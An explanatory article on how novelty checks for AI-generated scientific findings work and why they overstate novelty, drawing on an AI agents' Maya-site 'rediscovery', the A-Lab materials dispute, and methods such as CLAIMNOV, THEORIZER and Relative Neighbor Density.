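# Checking whether AI-generated scientific findings are new, and why automated novelty scores run too high

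## What a novelty check measures

A novelty check compares a scientific result with earlier work to find out whether the result was already known, and returns a verdict or a score. Peer reviewers and patent examiners have long done this by reading and remembering. AI systems now produce so many hypotheses, proofs and data analyses that few people could keep up by reading. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Auto-Research* that a complete machine-written paper can cost as little as $15, and that one system wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Most AI research systems therefore use a language model to make the comparison.

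A case from November 2026 shows how such a check can fail. Pietro Miotti, an AI researcher at Google, ran a private project in which 48 AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by themselves) searched lidar data from NASA. Lidar maps the ground from the air with laser pulses, some of which pass through gaps in the forest canopy and reveal the shape of the ground below. The agents turned data covering strips of Mexican jungle, about 1,200 square kilometres in all, into images and searched them for pyramids, platforms and plazas. By morning they had flagged many possible settlements. Miotti told them to check the literature and the archives to find which of these were undiscovered, and a few hours later they singled out a hilltop with a levelled plaza and what looked like an oval pyramid. Miotti sent a report to Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History (INAH), which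 keeps the official register of sites. INAH replied that it had no site registered at that location. On this basis, Miotti announced in *My AI Agents Found an Unmapped Maya Site* a site that "as far as anyone can tell, no one had reported before".

Archaeologists had published the site the year before. Antipov (2026) reports in *48 нейросетей замахнулись на великое открытие. Вайб-археология врывается в науку с позором* that, less than a day after the story spread, the archaeologist Sarah Parcak identified the earlier publication, a 2025 paper by Francisco Estrada-Belli of Tulane University and colleagues. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* that Estrada-Belli also shared images of the site with Parcak. Miotti accepted the correction on 11 November, credited the paper's authors and retitled the post *My AI Agents (Re)discovered a Maya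 Site in 72 Hours*. In the new version, he wrote that the agents had "rediscovered it rather than discovered it".

Miotti's claim had rested on a query to INAH and a search of the literature. The query was bound to find nothing, because nobody had entered the site in the register. The failure of the literature search is more instructive, because Miotti's uncorrected post cites a paper that shows the site on page 14. The post lists it under further reading, as a study of how many people lived in the Maya lowlands, and nobody had connected it with the hilltop. Archaeologists customarily withhold site coordinates, as Miotti explained in remarks relayed by 袁 (2026), in *AI不到72小時就能找到馬雅新遺址？*, so recognising this site meant comparing the lidar image with the figures in published papers.

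### New to whom

A *finding* is a statement about the world or about mathematics that a system puts forward as a result, such as the claim here that a Maya centre lies on a particular hilltop. An *idea* is a plan that nobody has carried out yet. Much of the research on novelty checks concerns ideas, so applying its results to findings takes some care. The *reference set* is the prior work that the finding is compared against. A *prior source* is an earlier work that already contains the finding or something that directly implies it, such as the 2025 paper. A *novelty score* is a number or verdict on how new an output is relative to a reference set. Miotti in effect read INAH's reply as a novelty score, although INAH had only answered a question about its own records.

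"New" can mean at least four different things here, and the hilltop gets different answers.

The finding was new to the system, as far as anyone can tell, because the agents identified it from the images without having a description of it. This kind of novelty is evidence of what a system can do. Elizabeth Graham, a professor of Mesoamerican archaeology at University College London, gave Miotti credit for using AI to trace the mounds from lidar. But a finding that is new only to the system adds nothing to what archaeologists know. This kind of novelty is also hard to establish for language models, because the result may have been in their training text.

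The site was also new relative to a reference set, INAH's register. An automated check directly measures only this kind of novelty, which can change while the output stays the same. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) based a test on this in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*. They reworded published papers as research proposals and ran novelty checks on each proposal twice, once with the original paper in the reference set and once without it. Removing the paper changes the correct verdict from known to new, although the proposal is the same. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which reference set was used. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey of tests for AI research systems, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly note that some tests compare an idea with one particular published paper, and others with retrieved prior work or an expert's sense of the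 field, so the tests measure different things.

Scientists usually use "discovery" to mean a finding that is new to the published literature, and the hilltop was not new in this sense. Any reference set only approximates that literature. How well it does so depends on its coverage, which is the share of already known findings whose prior source it includes.

Hardly anything an archaeologist finds is new to everyone. Graham objected to the word "discovery" because people living nearby often know of a site long before anyone publishes it. When archaeologists announced the Maya city of Valeriana from lidar images, it was new to science, but Yucatán Magazine's *Archaeological restoration at El Meco a Maya settlement near Cancun* notes that there are modern structures near its core and a major highway close by. A local farmer guided Hiram Bingham, the American explorer who inspired Miotti, to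 Machu Picchu in 1911. Other researchers may also have found the same thing and not published it. A search of documents can't rule out either kind of prior knowledge, and presenting a novelty check as if it could would overstate the result.

### What novelty leaves out

A known finding can be correct. Miotti's agents went back to the raw laser returns and confirmed that the shapes at their site were really on the ground, under 10 to 17 metres of forest. This did not show whether anyone had already found the site. False statements are also often new, because nobody had a reason to publish them, so a system that invents its results could score very well on novelty.

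Importance is also separate from novelty. Ivan Šprajc, a co-author of the 2025 paper, said that identifying a structure adds little to knowledge by itself. Graham's view was that researchers already know of many unexplored Maya sites and lack the money to investigate them, so a few more make little difference. Some quantitative evidence comes from MLRC-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research competitions in which AI agents propose a method and then implement it. Ratings of a method's novelty had a rank correlation of −0.06 with how well the method worked, or practically none. As Zhang and colleagues caution, this does not make the novelty ratings wrong, since novelty and effectiveness are different quantities.

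Patent law requires an invention to be non-obvious as well as new. A result may be missing from the literature because any specialist could have got it in an afternoon but none saw the point. Miotti described the project as trying the most obvious thing on an old problem, and if the site had been unpublished, the finding would have been new despite the obvious method. The definition of a prior source rules out a few obvious findings, because it includes works that directly imply the finding. That surely covers a published theorem from which the finding follows in one line. It probably doesn't cover a theorem that implies the finding only through a clever argument, but where to draw the line is a matter of judgement.

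### How an automated check works

A *novelty checker* is the whole automated procedure, which typically has two stages. No language model can carefully compare an output with millions of papers, so the checker first searches a large collection for the works to compare. This step is called *retrieval*. It can use keywords, but many systems use *embedding similarity*. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. This is fast enough to compute over a very large collection, but it is crude. "The drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" share nearly all their content,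 so their vectors will probably be close even though the claims are opposite.

A language model called the *judge* makes the finer comparison between the output and the retrieved works, and decides whether the output is new. Liu and colleagues' checker, CLAIMNOV, is a fairly elaborate example. A small language model first splits a proposal into one to four *claims*, or parts that can be checked separately. For each claim, the system retrieves the nearest claims from earlier papers by embedding similarity. The small model then rates every pair from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (the earlier claim fully covers the new one), and a stronger model uses all this evidence to decide whether the proposal passes. If it fails, the system also names the earlier paper responsible, so that a person can check it.

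Two rates describe how well a checker performs. The *catch rate* is the share of already known outputs that it rejects, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of new outputs that it rejects. Both are needed because a checker could get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything, or avoid false alarms by passing everything. CLAIMNOV rejected 367 of 380 disguised copies of published papers, a catch rate of 97%. It also rejected 1.5% of 400 ideas that researchers later published in some form.

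Those are good figures, but the test was easier than ordinary use. Liu and colleagues had put the original of every disguised paper in the reference set, alongside at most 19 others. The 97% therefore measures how well the checker recognises a prior source in a small set that contains it. In ordinary use, the source may be one of millions of documents, or the checker may not be able to search it at all.

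### What an empty search shows

One prior source is enough to refute a claim of novelty. Page 14 of the 2025 paper outweighed a search of the literature by AI agents and a written reply from a national authority, and anyone with the paper could look and see that it did. A search that finds nothing leaves no comparable object to inspect. It establishes that a particular procedure, applied to a particular reference set, came back empty, and so it can only fail to refute the claim. (Refutations can be mistaken too, if the alleged prior source covers the same topic without containing the finding. But the person making the refutation has to name a document, which makes the mistake fairly easy to expose.)

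An empty search is still some evidence that a finding is new, and we can estimate roughly how much. A checker catches a known finding only if the reference set contains the prior source, retrieval returns it, and the judge recognises it. Suppose, for illustration, that these steps succeed 90%, 80% and 90% of the time. The checker would then catch about 65% of known findings, the product of the three rates.

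Now let p be the share of a system's outputs that were already known, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. Among the outputs that pass the check, the share that is nevertheless old is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If a checker catches 65% of the outputs that were already known (c = 0.65) and never flags a new one, the share of passing outputs that are old depends on how many were known to begin with. It is about 26% if half of all outputs were already known, and about 76% if 90% were. Interpreting the checker's verdict therefore requires an estimate of p, the share of all outputs that were already known.

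There were grounds for setting p high for the Maya site, because archaeologists had already studied this kind of data. Schroder (2020) described lidar from NASA's G-LiHT instrument as a free resource for studying ancient settlement, and Tulane University's *Ancient Maya population may have topped 16 million, Tulane research shows* lists reanalysed NASA lidar among the materials of the 2025 paper. If a search found nothing, someone who knew this would have been suspicious and looked harder.

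### Where the checks sit, and what errors cost

AI research systems use novelty scores at several stages, and the harm an error does depends on the stage. Most often, the scores are used early on to filter ideas. The AI Scientist, a system that goes from an idea to a finished paper, repeatedly searches the literature before it accepts an idea. Another system, CoI-Agent, rejects ideas that are too close to prior work and generates replacements. If a filter passes a known idea, the system wastes computing time repeating old work and later stages build on the mistake, though reviewers can still catch it. Wrongly rejecting a new idea is harder to correct, because the idea is discarded before any person has seen it. Filters that judge a proposal as a whole may also reject a new contribution because it was combined with an established one.

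Some systems treat the score as advice, and a model revises the idea in response. A wrong score can then misdirect the revision, perhaps away from something that was already new. Other systems rank ideas or outputs and take the best forward. An error that raised every score by the same amount would not change the ranking, but uneven errors can. An output from a field whose literature the reference set covers badly will tend to look newer than it is, and can displace one that is actually newer.

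When a system or its user reports a result as new, much of the harm from a mistaken novelty check falls on other people. Wrongly judging the result to be already known may keep a real discovery out of print or credit it to an earlier author who did not make it. Missing a prior source takes credit from those who did the work, and specialists have to spend time correcting the error. Šprajc worried that claims from amateurs with AI tools would overwhelm archaeologists, and had received a message from another AI "discoverer" that same day. Corrections also spread more slowly than announcements. On 15 November, four days after Miotti had conceded the point, Handley (2026) still presented the site as unknown in the headline of *Un investigador de Google utilizó 48 agentes de inteligencia artificial*.

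## Stating the finding and choosing the reference set

Before any scoring starts, whoever runs a novelty check has to decide how to state the finding and which reference set to compare it with.

### Splitting the finding into claims

Most reported findings contain several claims, which are rarely all new or all old. Liu and colleagues argue for checking each claim separately, because even highly original papers are seldom original in every contribution. To test this, they added one established contribution to each of 100 proposals that they had reason to treat as new. CLAIMNOV, which checks claim by claim, still passed 91 of the proposals as new, while the strongest existing check passed 76.

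An empirical claim has four parts that matter for the comparison: the conditions under which it holds, the variables it connects, the relationship between them, and the result (the direction or size of the effect). In mathematics, a theorem's hypotheses serve as the conditions. Some systems already write their output in roughly this form. THEORIZER (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026, *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*) reads research papers and produces scientific laws, each with a scope and a list of supporting evidence. CLAIMNOV stores a claim as an attribute (for example, accuracy on a standard image-recognition test) and a value (a rise from 30.1% to 76.9%), so that the judge compares two works on the same quantity.

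Suppose a system that analyses farm data reports that mildly salty irrigation water sweetens both ordinary tomatoes in the field and cherry tomatoes in greenhouses, and that the plants' offspring also bear sweeter fruit, even when watered with fresh water. Suppose also that the literature contains several field trials of salty irrigation on ordinary tomatoes, but nothing on greenhouse cherry tomatoes or on offspring.

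| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Ordinary tomatoes, open field | Cherry tomatoes, greenhouse | Offspring of salted plants, fresh water |
| Variables | Salt in water, sugar in fruit | Salt in water, sugar in fruit | Salt in the parent's water, sugar in the offspring's fruit |
| Relationship | Salt raises sugar | Salt raises sugar | Salt raises sugar in the next generation |
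| Result | 15% more sugar | 12% more sugar | 5% more sugar |
| Closest earlier work | Field trials with similar results | The same field trials | None |
| Verdict | Known | Variation | New |

A judge that had to give one verdict could go wrong in either direction. It might match the finding to the field trials and reject it, discarding the claim about offspring. Or it might pass the finding because no earlier paper contains the whole statement, and the system's owner might then announce as a new finding that salt sweetens tomatoes.

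Splitting also changes where to search. Any prior source for the third claim is probably in the literature on how plants pass on responses to stress, and it may be about rice. A search based on the full statement would mostly return papers about tomatoes and salt.

A finding can be split too far. Sometimes the new part is a connection, such as showing that two known effects have the same cause. The list of claims then needs to include the connection separately, because each effect alone is already known.

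### Extra conditions and vague wording

Adding conditions makes almost any statement formally new. Suppose 1,000 earlier works report that salt sweetens tomatoes, and each extra condition (the variety, the type of greenhouse, the month of planting) holds in a tenth of them, independently of the others. Three conditions leave one matching work on average, and a fourth leaves 0.1. If a system reports its findings with four or five such details, they will rarely match an earlier work exactly, even when the effect is well known.

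The definition of a prior source gives some protection, since it includes works that directly imply the finding. But every experiment has its own conditions, so a strict reader can always object that the earlier trial did not cover this greenhouse. A reasonable test is to delete the condition from the finding and ask whether anyone who knew the earlier result would have expected the condition to change the answer. If salt had made cherry tomatoes less sweet, the condition would clearly matter. A condition that only records where the data came from should not count towards novelty.

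Some definitions do let it count. The checker in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) treats an idea as new if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation method. A unique combination of these also qualifies, as does applying them in a new domain. The rule is explicit, so two people can apply it and compare their results. But an idea fails only if a single paper matches it on every aspect, so adding aspects to the rule can only increase the number of ideas that count as new. If applied to findings, the rule would probably pass the greenhouse claim as a new application.

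Vague wording can also make a known finding look new. "Irrigation chemistry modulates fruit quality" could refer to salt and sugar, or to fertiliser and firmness. A judge comparing it with a field trial of salty water sees partial overlap at best, and may call the statement new because no earlier author wrote anything quite like it. Newly coined names are worse, since nobody can have used them before. The remedy is to rewrite the claim before searching, stating what was measured in the words a specialist would use. It also helps to write a second, more general version, because the earlier author may have published that one.

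### What to compare it with

A closed list of prior findings is the simplest reference set. Everyone who runs the check uses the same list, which makes closed lists good for testing checkers, as in Liu and colleagues' test with disguised papers. How well a closed list shows that a finding is new to the literature depends on its coverage, and in a fast-moving field, a list of a few hundred papers probably has gaps within months.

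Another convenient reference set is the papers that the system itself read. Comparing the finding with them is useful for checking whether the system has restated its input, but shows little else. The system may also have learned the result in training from a paper it did not retrieve.

A checker can instead retrieve papers for each output. Shahid and colleagues' system gathers candidates with keyword queries and a search on the whole idea, keeps the 100 nearest by embedding similarity, and has a language model choose the 10 most relevant. When two of the researchers judged 51 ideas against papers chosen in a similar way, they found that the top papers were often not enough, and sometimes drew on their own knowledge of the field. In a second round they judged only by the supplied papers, using the explicit definition of novelty and two categories instead of three. Their agreement, measured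 by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.64 to 0.68, but with so few ideas the increase may be noise. The second round also tested only whether an idea was new relative to the supplied papers, so an expert who remembered an earlier source outside them had to ignore it.

Comparing every output with an entire literature index would cost too much, though it would be better in principle. Jansen and colleagues put the cost of their novelty evaluation at $2.46 per law for about 70 papers, or 3.5 cents a paper. At that rate, checking one law against 100 million papers would cost about $3.5 million. In practice, a check against a whole index therefore covers only the papers retrieved from it, although anyone who doubts the result can search the index again in another way.

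### Qualified novelty

Jansen and colleagues make this limit unusually clear by calling their measure *qualified novelty*, meaning novelty relative to the papers retrieved for the question that a law was supposed to answer.

They began with 50 recent papers on AI and language processing, and used a model to turn each into a general question and a specific one. For each of the 100 questions, THEORIZER retrieved up to 100 papers. The language model GPT-4.1 then wrote laws both from the extracted contents of the papers and from memory alone, each time with two prompts, one emphasising accuracy and the other novelty.

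For the novelty evaluation, Jansen and colleagues drew 100 laws at random from each of these four groups. A small model, GPT-5-mini, compared each law separately with every paper retrieved for its question, an average of 66 papers for the accuracy prompt and 71 for the novelty prompt. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read all the comparisons and gave a final decision on each of seven kinds of novelty. The researchers put the comparisons least favourable to novelty last in its input, where they expected it to be most sensitive to them. The table shows the share of laws judged new in each way.

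| Kind of novelty | Accuracy prompt, from memory | Accuracy prompt, with papers | Novelty prompt, from memory | Novelty prompt, with papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New effect | 69% | 36% | 99% | 90% |
| New explanation of a known effect | 79% | 49% | 96% | 90% |
| Unification of separate ideas | 80% | 68% | 97% | 92% |
| Wider scope | 87% | 82% | 99% | 96% |
| New limit on scope | 42% | 36% | 100% | 96% |
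| Reframing in other concepts | 76% | 50% | 99% | 77% |
| Synthesis across studies | 82% | 70% | 100% | 98% |

With the accuracy prompt, the laws most often counted as new because they widened the scope of something known. New effects and new limits on scope were much rarer. With the novelty prompt, almost every law counted as new in almost every respect.

The 90% for new effects in the last column means that, for 90 of 100 laws, the judging models did not consider the effect already established in a set of about 71 papers. It does not mean that 90% of the effects were unknown to science, and Jansen and colleagues say that overlap with other work may exist. The researchers had also dropped the laws that the generating model itself labelled as existing or closely related to existing work, which made up between 1% and 18% of the laws, depending on the group.

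The gap between the first two columns is harder to interpret. Laws written from memory looked newer than laws written from the papers. Jansen and colleagues suggest that reading the papers anchored the model to them, or that the model can produce new contributions from memory. The comparison itself could also explain the gap. Laws written from the 66 papers will tend to overlap with them, but a law recalled from memory may come from a different paper, and this comparison would count it as new.

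Their worked example shows how generous the decisions could be. The question concerned step-by-step help and conversational strategies in AI tutoring systems. The resulting law said that a tutoring system with several simulated characters, such as a teacher and classmates, makes students feel more engaged than one with a single character or none. Although the reference set had been retrieved for a somewhat different question, the judge found three or four papers in it with direct experimental evidence for the effect. It nevertheless graded the effect as only peripherally known, partly because 43 of 59 papers had not studied it. That is weak reasoning, because papers on other subjects do not make the effect any less known. (The counts themselves look unreliable. The evaluation covered 54 papers, yet the judge's totals range from 43 to 63.)

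The judge rated the same law "genuinely new" in four other respects, including scope. A finding can easily be new in scope if it claims more than the evidence supports. Earlier authors had limited their conclusions to the courses and students they had studied, and the law extended them to schools and universities generally.

Qualified novelty also does not indicate whether a law is true. Jansen and colleagues looked for tests of the laws' predictions in papers from the following six months. Among the laws for which they found tests, average support was about 90% with the accuracy prompt. With the novelty prompt, it was 61% for laws written from papers and 34% for laws written from memory, though few of these laws had been tested at all. A separate novelty rating on a scale from 1 to 10 rose only from 5.8 with the accuracy prompt to between 6.1 and 6.3 with the novelty prompt, so the size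 of the difference in novelty also depends on the measure used.

### Structured databases and the A-Lab

Some kinds of finding, such as a protein sequence, a crystal structure or the location of an archaeological site, can be looked up in a database that has a field for them. This avoids most of the trouble with wording, but errors are still possible, as a dispute over the A-Lab showed. The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that mixes and heats powders, measures the products by X-ray diffraction and uses algorithms to identify them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, published in Nature in November 2023, reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

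The screening had been fairly careful. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, as the corrected article is now called. They took candidates from the Materials Project, a database of computed materials, and kept those marked as absent from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of crystal structures known from experiment. They then removed compositions that appeared in a handbook of inorganic substances or in a dataset that software extracted from more than 24,000 publications. This left 432 candidates. Tests of stability in air cut the list to 146, and the targets came from these.

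Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the published data and concluded that none of the materials was new. Their main objection concerned disorder. Two similar metals in a crystal may each occupy their own positions (an ordered crystal) or share the same positions at random (a disordered one). The Materials Project represents every compound as ordered, because the standard calculations cannot handle a fraction of an atom. An ordered version of a well-known disordered compound can therefore look like a new material, since the ICSD has no entry for that exact structure. If the laboratory then makes the disordered compound, it has made a material that was already known.

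Leeman and colleagues judged this likely for 24 of the 36 products classed as full successes. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was meant to have magnesium and nickel in an ordered arrangement. That arrangement should produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21°, but the peak was missing. The atomic spacing matched that expected of a random three-to-one mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, and chemists had studied such mixtures for years. For another compound, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would have settled the question was at 9.3°, just below the 10° at which the A-Lab's measurements started.

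The claim "the A-Lab made ordered Mg₃NiO₄" specifies a composition and an atomic arrangement. The composition was already known, so only the arrangement made the claim formally new. The evidence therefore had to support that arrangement, and it did not. Leeman and colleagues conclude that anyone announcing a new material should say what is new about it and give evidence for that, including a comparison with known materials that might have formed instead.

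Their own analysis used diffraction patterns traced from published figures, which they acknowledge are of lower quality than the original data, and they do not present their alternative identifications as definitive. But they only needed to show that known materials explained the patterns about as well, and they did so fairly convincingly for many of the compounds.

The A-Lab's researchers replied soon after the first criticism. According to Leeman and colleagues, they conceded that the system fell short of human standards, but maintained that it could quickly prove that a substance can be made and said that the materials were new to the A-Lab. In a formal *Author Correction* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". After re-analysing the diffraction patterns by hand, with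 peer review, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also removed the word "novel" from the paper's title, although PubMed Central's copy of the corrected article still has a summary line crediting the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

The two sides still count successes differently. The corrected article accepts either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, on the grounds that the computed database could represent only the ordered one. Leeman and colleagues reject this because order affects properties such as magnetism and conductivity. They would credit the A-Lab with at most three correct syntheses. The 36 confirmed successes are evidence that the laboratory can make a chosen compound, but the correction no longer presents them as discoveries.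 The original novelty claim now holds only relative to the material the system was given.

### Dates, full text, terminology and language

In the supplement to the corrected article, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or closely related materials, target by target. The list is useful because it shows how searches miss prior sources.

Many of the matches are hard to see because the earlier authors wrote the formula differently. The target MgNi(PO₃)₄ appears in a 1991 paper as Ni₂₋ₓMgₓP₄O₁₂, which is the same composition when x is 1. Mg₃NiO₄ appears in an article about magnetism as the member of the series NiₚMg₁₋ₚO with p equal to 0.25. A search for the formula as the A-Lab wrote it would find neither. Shahid and colleagues warn that a keyword search also easily misses a paper whose authors chose other words. Before searching, it helps to list synonyms, the general families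 the finding belongs to, and neighbouring fields where someone might have come across it for another purpose. The A-Lab's list, for example, includes a study of pigments. Leeman and colleagues point out that five of the targets are related to Naples yellow, a pigment that has been lost and rediscovered several times since the ancient Egyptians used variants of it.

Searching abstracts is easy, and many checkers search nothing else. CLAIMNOV's tests, for instance, supplied only the titles and abstracts of earlier papers, which often leave out secondary results. Quarez, Abraham and Mentré reported Ba₆Na₂V₂Sb₂O₁₇ in 2003 as one of a family of compounds, with the details in the seventh table of their paper. The title gives a general formula and the elements that can fill it, so a chemist could work out the match, but a text search for the compound would probably fail. Similarly, the prior source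 for the Maya hilltop showed it only in an image on page 14. Full text would help in such cases, but it takes more computing to process, and publishers restrict access to much of it. THEORIZER works only in fields where most papers are free to download.

A search can miss an earlier report in another language even when the formula is the same. Müller-Buschbaum and Martin described one of the A-Lab's targets in German in 1992 and, following German usage, wrote the formula with decimal commas, as Ba₄,₅Ca₁,₅La₂Fe₄O₁₅. The supplement cites a French paper from 1988 for another target. A structured database helps here because a curator has already translated the result into a standard form. Both materials had entries in one, the ICSD, but the A-Lab's screening still missed them because it relied on a label for the ordered structures. For at least five other targets, the supplement gives an earlier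 report but no code in any structure database.

The end date of the reference set should depend on why novelty is being checked. To decide whether a system deserves credit for a discovery, the set should end on the day the system produced the finding. Someone deciding whether to publish today should search up to today. The two rules give different answers for the A-Lab's compound CaFe₂P₂O₉. Mineralogists reported it in 2023 as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, after the A-Lab's researchers had submitted their manuscript but before Leeman and colleagues assessed the compound. Leeman and colleagues counted it as already reported, which was correct by the time the A-Lab's paper was published.

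Researchers may use an old snapshot deliberately. Google DeepMind, which produced another of the databases behind the A-Lab's targets, trained its prediction system on a 2021 copy of the ICSD. Other chemists later made some of the predicted materials, which supported the predictions. But it would be a mistake to use the same snapshot to call a material new in 2023. Early coverage also matters because several of the A-Lab's prior sources date from 1985 and 1986, and an index with few entries from before 2000 could easily lack them.

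### Estimating coverage from two searches

The person running a check can estimate how many works were missed by comparing the overlap between two independent searches. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark and release a first catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second.

Let N be the unknown number of relevant works. The first search finds n₁ of them, the second finds n₂, and m works appear in both. The first search has found a share n₁/N of all relevant works. If the searches are independent, it should have found about the same share of the works that the second search returned, which is m/n₂. Setting the two shares equal gives

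N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one search finds 30 relevant works, the other finds 24, and 18 are in both. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the searches found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different works, so about 4 are missing and coverage is about 90%. The first search alone covered about 75%, and the second about 60%.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. An overlap of 15 instead of 18 would have given a total of 48, with 39 found and coverage of 81%. If the overlap is zero, the formula gives no answer, but the lack of overlap suggests that a lot is missing.

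The larger worry is the independence assumption, which requires that a work found by one search is as likely as any other to be found by the second. Real searches tend to find the same easy works, those in English with plain titles and many citations. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low, so coverage looks better than it is. Suppose there were another 20 relevant works, all in German, that neither search could reach. The counts would still be 30, 24 and 18, and the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 60 and coverage would be 60% instead of 90%.

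The estimated total can also be too high if the two searches tend to find different papers, for example because one covers mostly physics journals and the other mostly chemistry. Their results then overlap less than those of independent searches would. Searches that miss the same papers are probably much more common, so it is safer to treat the estimated total as a minimum and the estimated coverage as a maximum.

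The searches should differ in as many ways as possible, because a keyword search and an embedding search of the same index will both miss any paper the index lacks. Shahid and colleagues' checker combines several kinds of search but runs them all through one service, Semantic Scholar. It might be better to combine an automated search of such an index with a search by a specialist, who follows citations backwards from a review article without seeing the automated results.

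The estimate also measures coverage of relevant works as a group, while a novelty check depends on finding the prior source. If that source were equally likely to be any of the 40 works, 90% coverage would leave a 10% chance of missing it. The real chance is probably higher, because a source that has gone unnoticed so far is likely to be one of the harder ones to find.

One can also apply the formula to a large batch of outputs. If one search finds a prior source for 30 outputs, another for 24, and both succeed for 18, then about 40 outputs were already known, and about 4 of those passed as new because both searches missed them. This gives a rough estimate of the share of known outputs, which is needed to interpret a search that finds nothing, but the estimate is again likely to be too low.

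## Scoring a finding against the reference set

A finding is not new if even one earlier source reports it, so a novelty score should depend strongly on whether the reference set contains a close match and hardly at all on how many papers cover the same topic. Existing methods vary widely in how well they do this. Most were designed for research ideas or whole papers, but each takes a text and a reference set, so it can score a finding in the same way.

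### Similarity to the nearest earlier text

The cheapest method embeds the finding and every work in the reference set, then measures how far away the nearest work is:

novelty = 1 − (largest cosine similarity to any work in the reference set).

If the closest abstract has a similarity of 0.85, the finding scores 0.15.

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested this score and several others without needing anyone to label papers as new or old. They scored papers on ten AI research topics against earlier papers, changed the set of earlier papers in ways that should raise or lower the score, and counted how often it moved in the right direction. Adding an exact copy of the paper to the set lowered the nearest-text score practically every time, and adding a paraphrase lowered it 99% of the time. Scattering a quarter of the paper's claims,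 reworded, across several earlier papers lowered it only 66% of the time. In that test, no single earlier paper looked much like the whole work.

The method also tends to miss the prior work that reviewers cite when they dispute a paper's novelty. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a peer reviewer had named an earlier work in such a dispute. Adding the named work to the reference set lowered the score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, the score stayed the same because some other paper was already nearer. The named work was typically about the eighth nearest, so a person reading down the list of nearest papers would often have found it.

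Some systems soften the method by mixing in a language model's opinion. *LigBench* (2026), a test for systems that generate research ideas, retrieves related papers, combines their similarities into one number and converts it to a novelty score that falls as similarity rises. The final score is

0.7 × (similarity-based novelty) + 0.3 × (the language model's own estimate).

Suppose both parts run from 0 to 1, and an old idea arrives in unfamiliar words. The similarity part might be 0.9. Even if the language model identifies the idea as old and gives it 0.1, the final score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The similarity part is weighted more heavily because its calculation is considered objective, but that objectivity is little help in judging whether the content is new, because the calculation measures wording.

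Similarity scores also have no natural cutoff between new and old findings. A similarity of 0.85 might indicate a near copy in one field but be ordinary for two papers in another.

### Relative Neighbor Density

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, address this last problem by comparing the surroundings of an idea with the surroundings of its neighbours. Their method, Relative Neighbor Density (RND), has three steps:

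1. Embed the idea and find the P papers nearest to it.
2. For the idea, and for each of those P papers, calculate the mean cosine distance to its own Q nearest papers. For a text with vector v and nearest papers v₁ to v_Q, this is ND(v) = [d(v, v₁) + … + d(v, v_Q)] / Q, where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
3. Score the idea by the share of its P neighbours whose ND is no larger than its own, multiplied by 100.

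Wang and colleagues use P = 100 and Q = 50. ND stands for "neighbor density", a confusing name because ND is a distance, so a higher value means the papers are further apart. A score of 90 means the idea's spot is at least as sparse as those of 90 of its 100 neighbours.

The comparison accounts for some fields being more crowded than others. Here are two invented findings, with five neighbours each to keep the example short.

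| | Sparse field | Crowded field |
|---|---|---|
| ND of the finding | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| ND of its neighbours | 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.28, 0.35 | 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.14, 0.18 |
| RND score | 80 | 80 |

RND gives the two findings the same score because each is more isolated than four of its five neighbours. Mean distance alone would make the finding in the sparse field look twice as novel.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on papers from the machine learning conference NeurIPS and the journal Nature Medicine. They labeled recent papers as novel and the most cited older papers as no longer novel. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen novel paper above a randomly chosen old one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

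| Test | RND | Mean distance alone |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, new against old | 0.820 | 0.851 |
| Nature Medicine, new against old | 0.765 | 0.757 |
| New Nature Medicine against old NeurIPS | 0.795 | 0.395 |

The comparison with neighbours made little difference within one field but mattered a great deal across fields, where mean distance alone did worse than guessing and another distance-based score from the literature did worse still, at 0.362. A likely reason is that the index held about 25 million biomedical papers and only 2.6 million from arXiv, so even a new medical paper had close neighbours. RND's extra searches therefore seem worth making mainly for ranking outputs from several fields together.

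The test was rather easy. One of the "non-novel" papers was *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the design behind today's language models and was plainly new in 2017. It now sits in a dense cluster of papers, many of which must have built on it. A score that separates famous old papers from recent ones may partly be detecting this later work, which a finding published once and then forgotten doesn't have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their old papers may be too easy to tell apart from the new ones.

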